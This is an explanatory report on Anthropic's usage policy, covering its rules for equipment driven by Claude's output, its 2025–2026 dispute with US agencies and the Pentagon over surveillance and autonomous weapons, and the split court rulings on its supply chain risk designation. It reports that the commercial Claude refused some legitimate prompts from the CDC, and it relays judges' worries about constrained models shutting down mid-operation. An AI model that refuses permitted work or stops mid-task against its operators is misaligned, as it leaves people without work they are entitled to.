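The 2026 text also introduced rules for physical equipment that acts on Claude's output without human approval. They cover six kinds of hardware:

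- vehicles, drones and robots that move where people may be present
- machinery strong enough to injure someone
- equipment that controls hazardous energy or materials
- devices that act on the human body, such as drug pumps
- safety systems, such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- industrial plants where a fault could injure workers or the public

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to Claude fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. Operating limits must not depend on the model. For example, a warehouse that lets Claude steer a forklift needs a speed limit in the forklift's own controller, where a mistaken or manipulated instruction cannot override it. The rules do not apply if a qualified person reviews Claude's commands before the equipment carries them out. Household devices are also exempt if they stay within the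 manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

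## The dispute with US agencies over surveillance and weapons, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, the month the revised policy took effect, US officials began complaining to the press about Anthropic's limits on surveillance. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, reported for the news site Semafor that Anthropic had refused to let contractors who worked with federal law enforcement use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they worried that Anthropic used vague terms so it could interpret its rules broadly, and that it enforced them selectively, based on politics. Anthropic declined to comment.

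The complaint about vagueness has some basis, since Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance". OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti read as allowing legally authorized monitoring. But Anthropic's general ban on tracking people without their consent was more broad than vague, because people under investigation rarely consent. The charge of selective enforcement is weaker, because Albergotti gives no example of Anthropic allowing one agency something it refused another, and notes that Anthropic's position had "long been in effect".

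### Negotiations with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already had much looser terms than these contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes a special usage policy that the Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to by January 2026. The policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, while the exception Anthropic had announced in June 2024 covered only analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

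Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block anything.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. At least for the Pentagon, this largely supports the forum user's suspicion that Anthropic might trade away any restriction it had not called a red line. Lin does not list the restrictions Anthropic was willing to give up.

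On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already exchanging emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei also argued publicly for limits in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February.

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly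 refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban prevented these companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

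Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 or 6 (accounts differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Many were still worried, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the designation.

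### The arguments on each side

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, across the whole population. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values".

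His main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and engage targets with no human involved, was that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He also said the guardrails they needed did not exist, though he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense. He had no objection to partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Better models could therefore remove much of his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would also make the surveillance he feared easier.

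The Pentagon objected to a supplier placing any restrictions on lawful military operations. In his February 27 post, which Lin's order reproduces, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's decisions. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He writes that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

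Michael offered two incidents as evidence. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, the Pentagon could reasonably object that a commander might have to wait for a company's answer during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

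Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

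The dispute matters most in borderline cases. For example, military analysts might want to search purchased phone records covering a million Americans to find one foreign agent's contacts. The search may be lawful, and the analysts may not consider it mass surveillance. The Pentagon's term would allow the search if it was lawful, but Anthropic's would let the company argue that even a lawful search breached the contract, if it learned of the search.

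### Why two courts ruled differently

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under one of them. So Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it on September 25, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined.

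| | San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product, whatever the motive |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Was the lack of advance notice lawful? | No; it violated due process | Yes; urgency justified it |
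| Designation | Unlawful | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

Michael had argued that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it an operational veto, and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin rejected that reading, holding that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The same restrictions had been in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition, but Lin found no sign that officials had considered less drastic measures than the designation.

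The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but it read the 2018 law as covering even well-meant changes to a product if they could deny the military its use. The majority wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations.

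This reasoning infers what Anthropic might train Claude to do from what it put in its contracts, and the two are different. A usage restriction cannot make a model stop working, and Anthropic could still have trained future versions differently if it had accepted the Pentagon's term. Other AI companies can do the same with their models, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The best defense of the majority is that Anthropic's refusal showed how it might use its control over training.

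In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and Lin saw no evidence of malice or negligence. The case shows that a model's built-in limits can obstruct legitimate work, but it does not show that Anthropic would sabotage a customer.

The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Lin treated Anthropic's statements about its red lines as protected speech, including those it made privately to the Pentagon. She relied on the language of the president's and Hegseth's posts, and on Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but treated its contract position separately, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for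 refusing a term the Pentagon "deemed essential".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not intend it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of usage restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking a designation.

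Her reading fits the usage terms better, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly and the Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A company that refuses the "any lawful use" term now risks being excluded from other contractors' Pentagon work as well as losing its own contract.

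### The position in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April. On September 3, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude again, but do not have to.

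On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, November 20, 2026) said the judges would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the San Francisco case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's earlier appeal of Lin's temporary March order was on hold in August while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

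The contract talks that Lin describes ended in early March, and in June Hegseth refused to reconsider the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic has kept talking to other parts of the government. In April Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials, and Lin wrote in August that the government and Anthropic were still discussing working together on it. Those talks may improve relations, but they would not by themselves lift the designation.

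### The November 2026 wording

The Usage Policy that took effect on November 12 prohibits much wider categories of use than "domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", terms it does not use. These prohibitions apply to every customer except those with a government contract that changes them.

The weapons section now covers operating weapons, which the 2024 and 2025 rules did not mention. The new text prohibits developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", even if a human makes every decision to fire. It also bans mounting weapons on drones and other unmanned vehicles, testing weapons, and planning the deployment of CBRN weapons. The wording distinguishes a military system's "weapons functionalities" from its other parts, so a company could probably use Claude to schedule engine maintenance for an armored vehicle, but not to write the software that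 aims its gun.

The surveillance ban covers monitoring even a single person's movements, online activities, communications or associations without consent, and building tools to do so. It has no exception for foreigners. Anthropic also prohibits compiling dossiers on people to harass, intimidate or surveil them. It permits anonymized analysis, journalism and tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, as long as none of these serves a banned purpose.

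In 2024 the policy's ban on criminal justice decisions named parole and sentencing. It now also covers making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge, arrest or prosecute someone. Human review can make using Claude acceptable for hiring or credit decisions, but not for these. Police and courts may use Claude for "legal research and analysis", but it is unclear whether "legal" also modifies "analysis". A detective who wants Claude to find suspicious transfers in a company's accounts could argue that this is permitted analysis. Anthropic could reply that listing suspicious transfers amounts to suggesting whom to investigate. The detective's position is therefore weaker than under the 2025 announcement, which described "analytical use cases" as permitted.

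Anthropic adds that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", as long as each use complies with the policy. A missile manufacturer can use Claude to prepare its payroll, and a police department can use it to draft a recruitment notice. The policy's specific bans still apply. A company that makes blasting charges for quarries can use Claude to answer customers' emails, but the policy prohibits designing explosives "to deliver lethal or destructive force", with no exception for industrial use.
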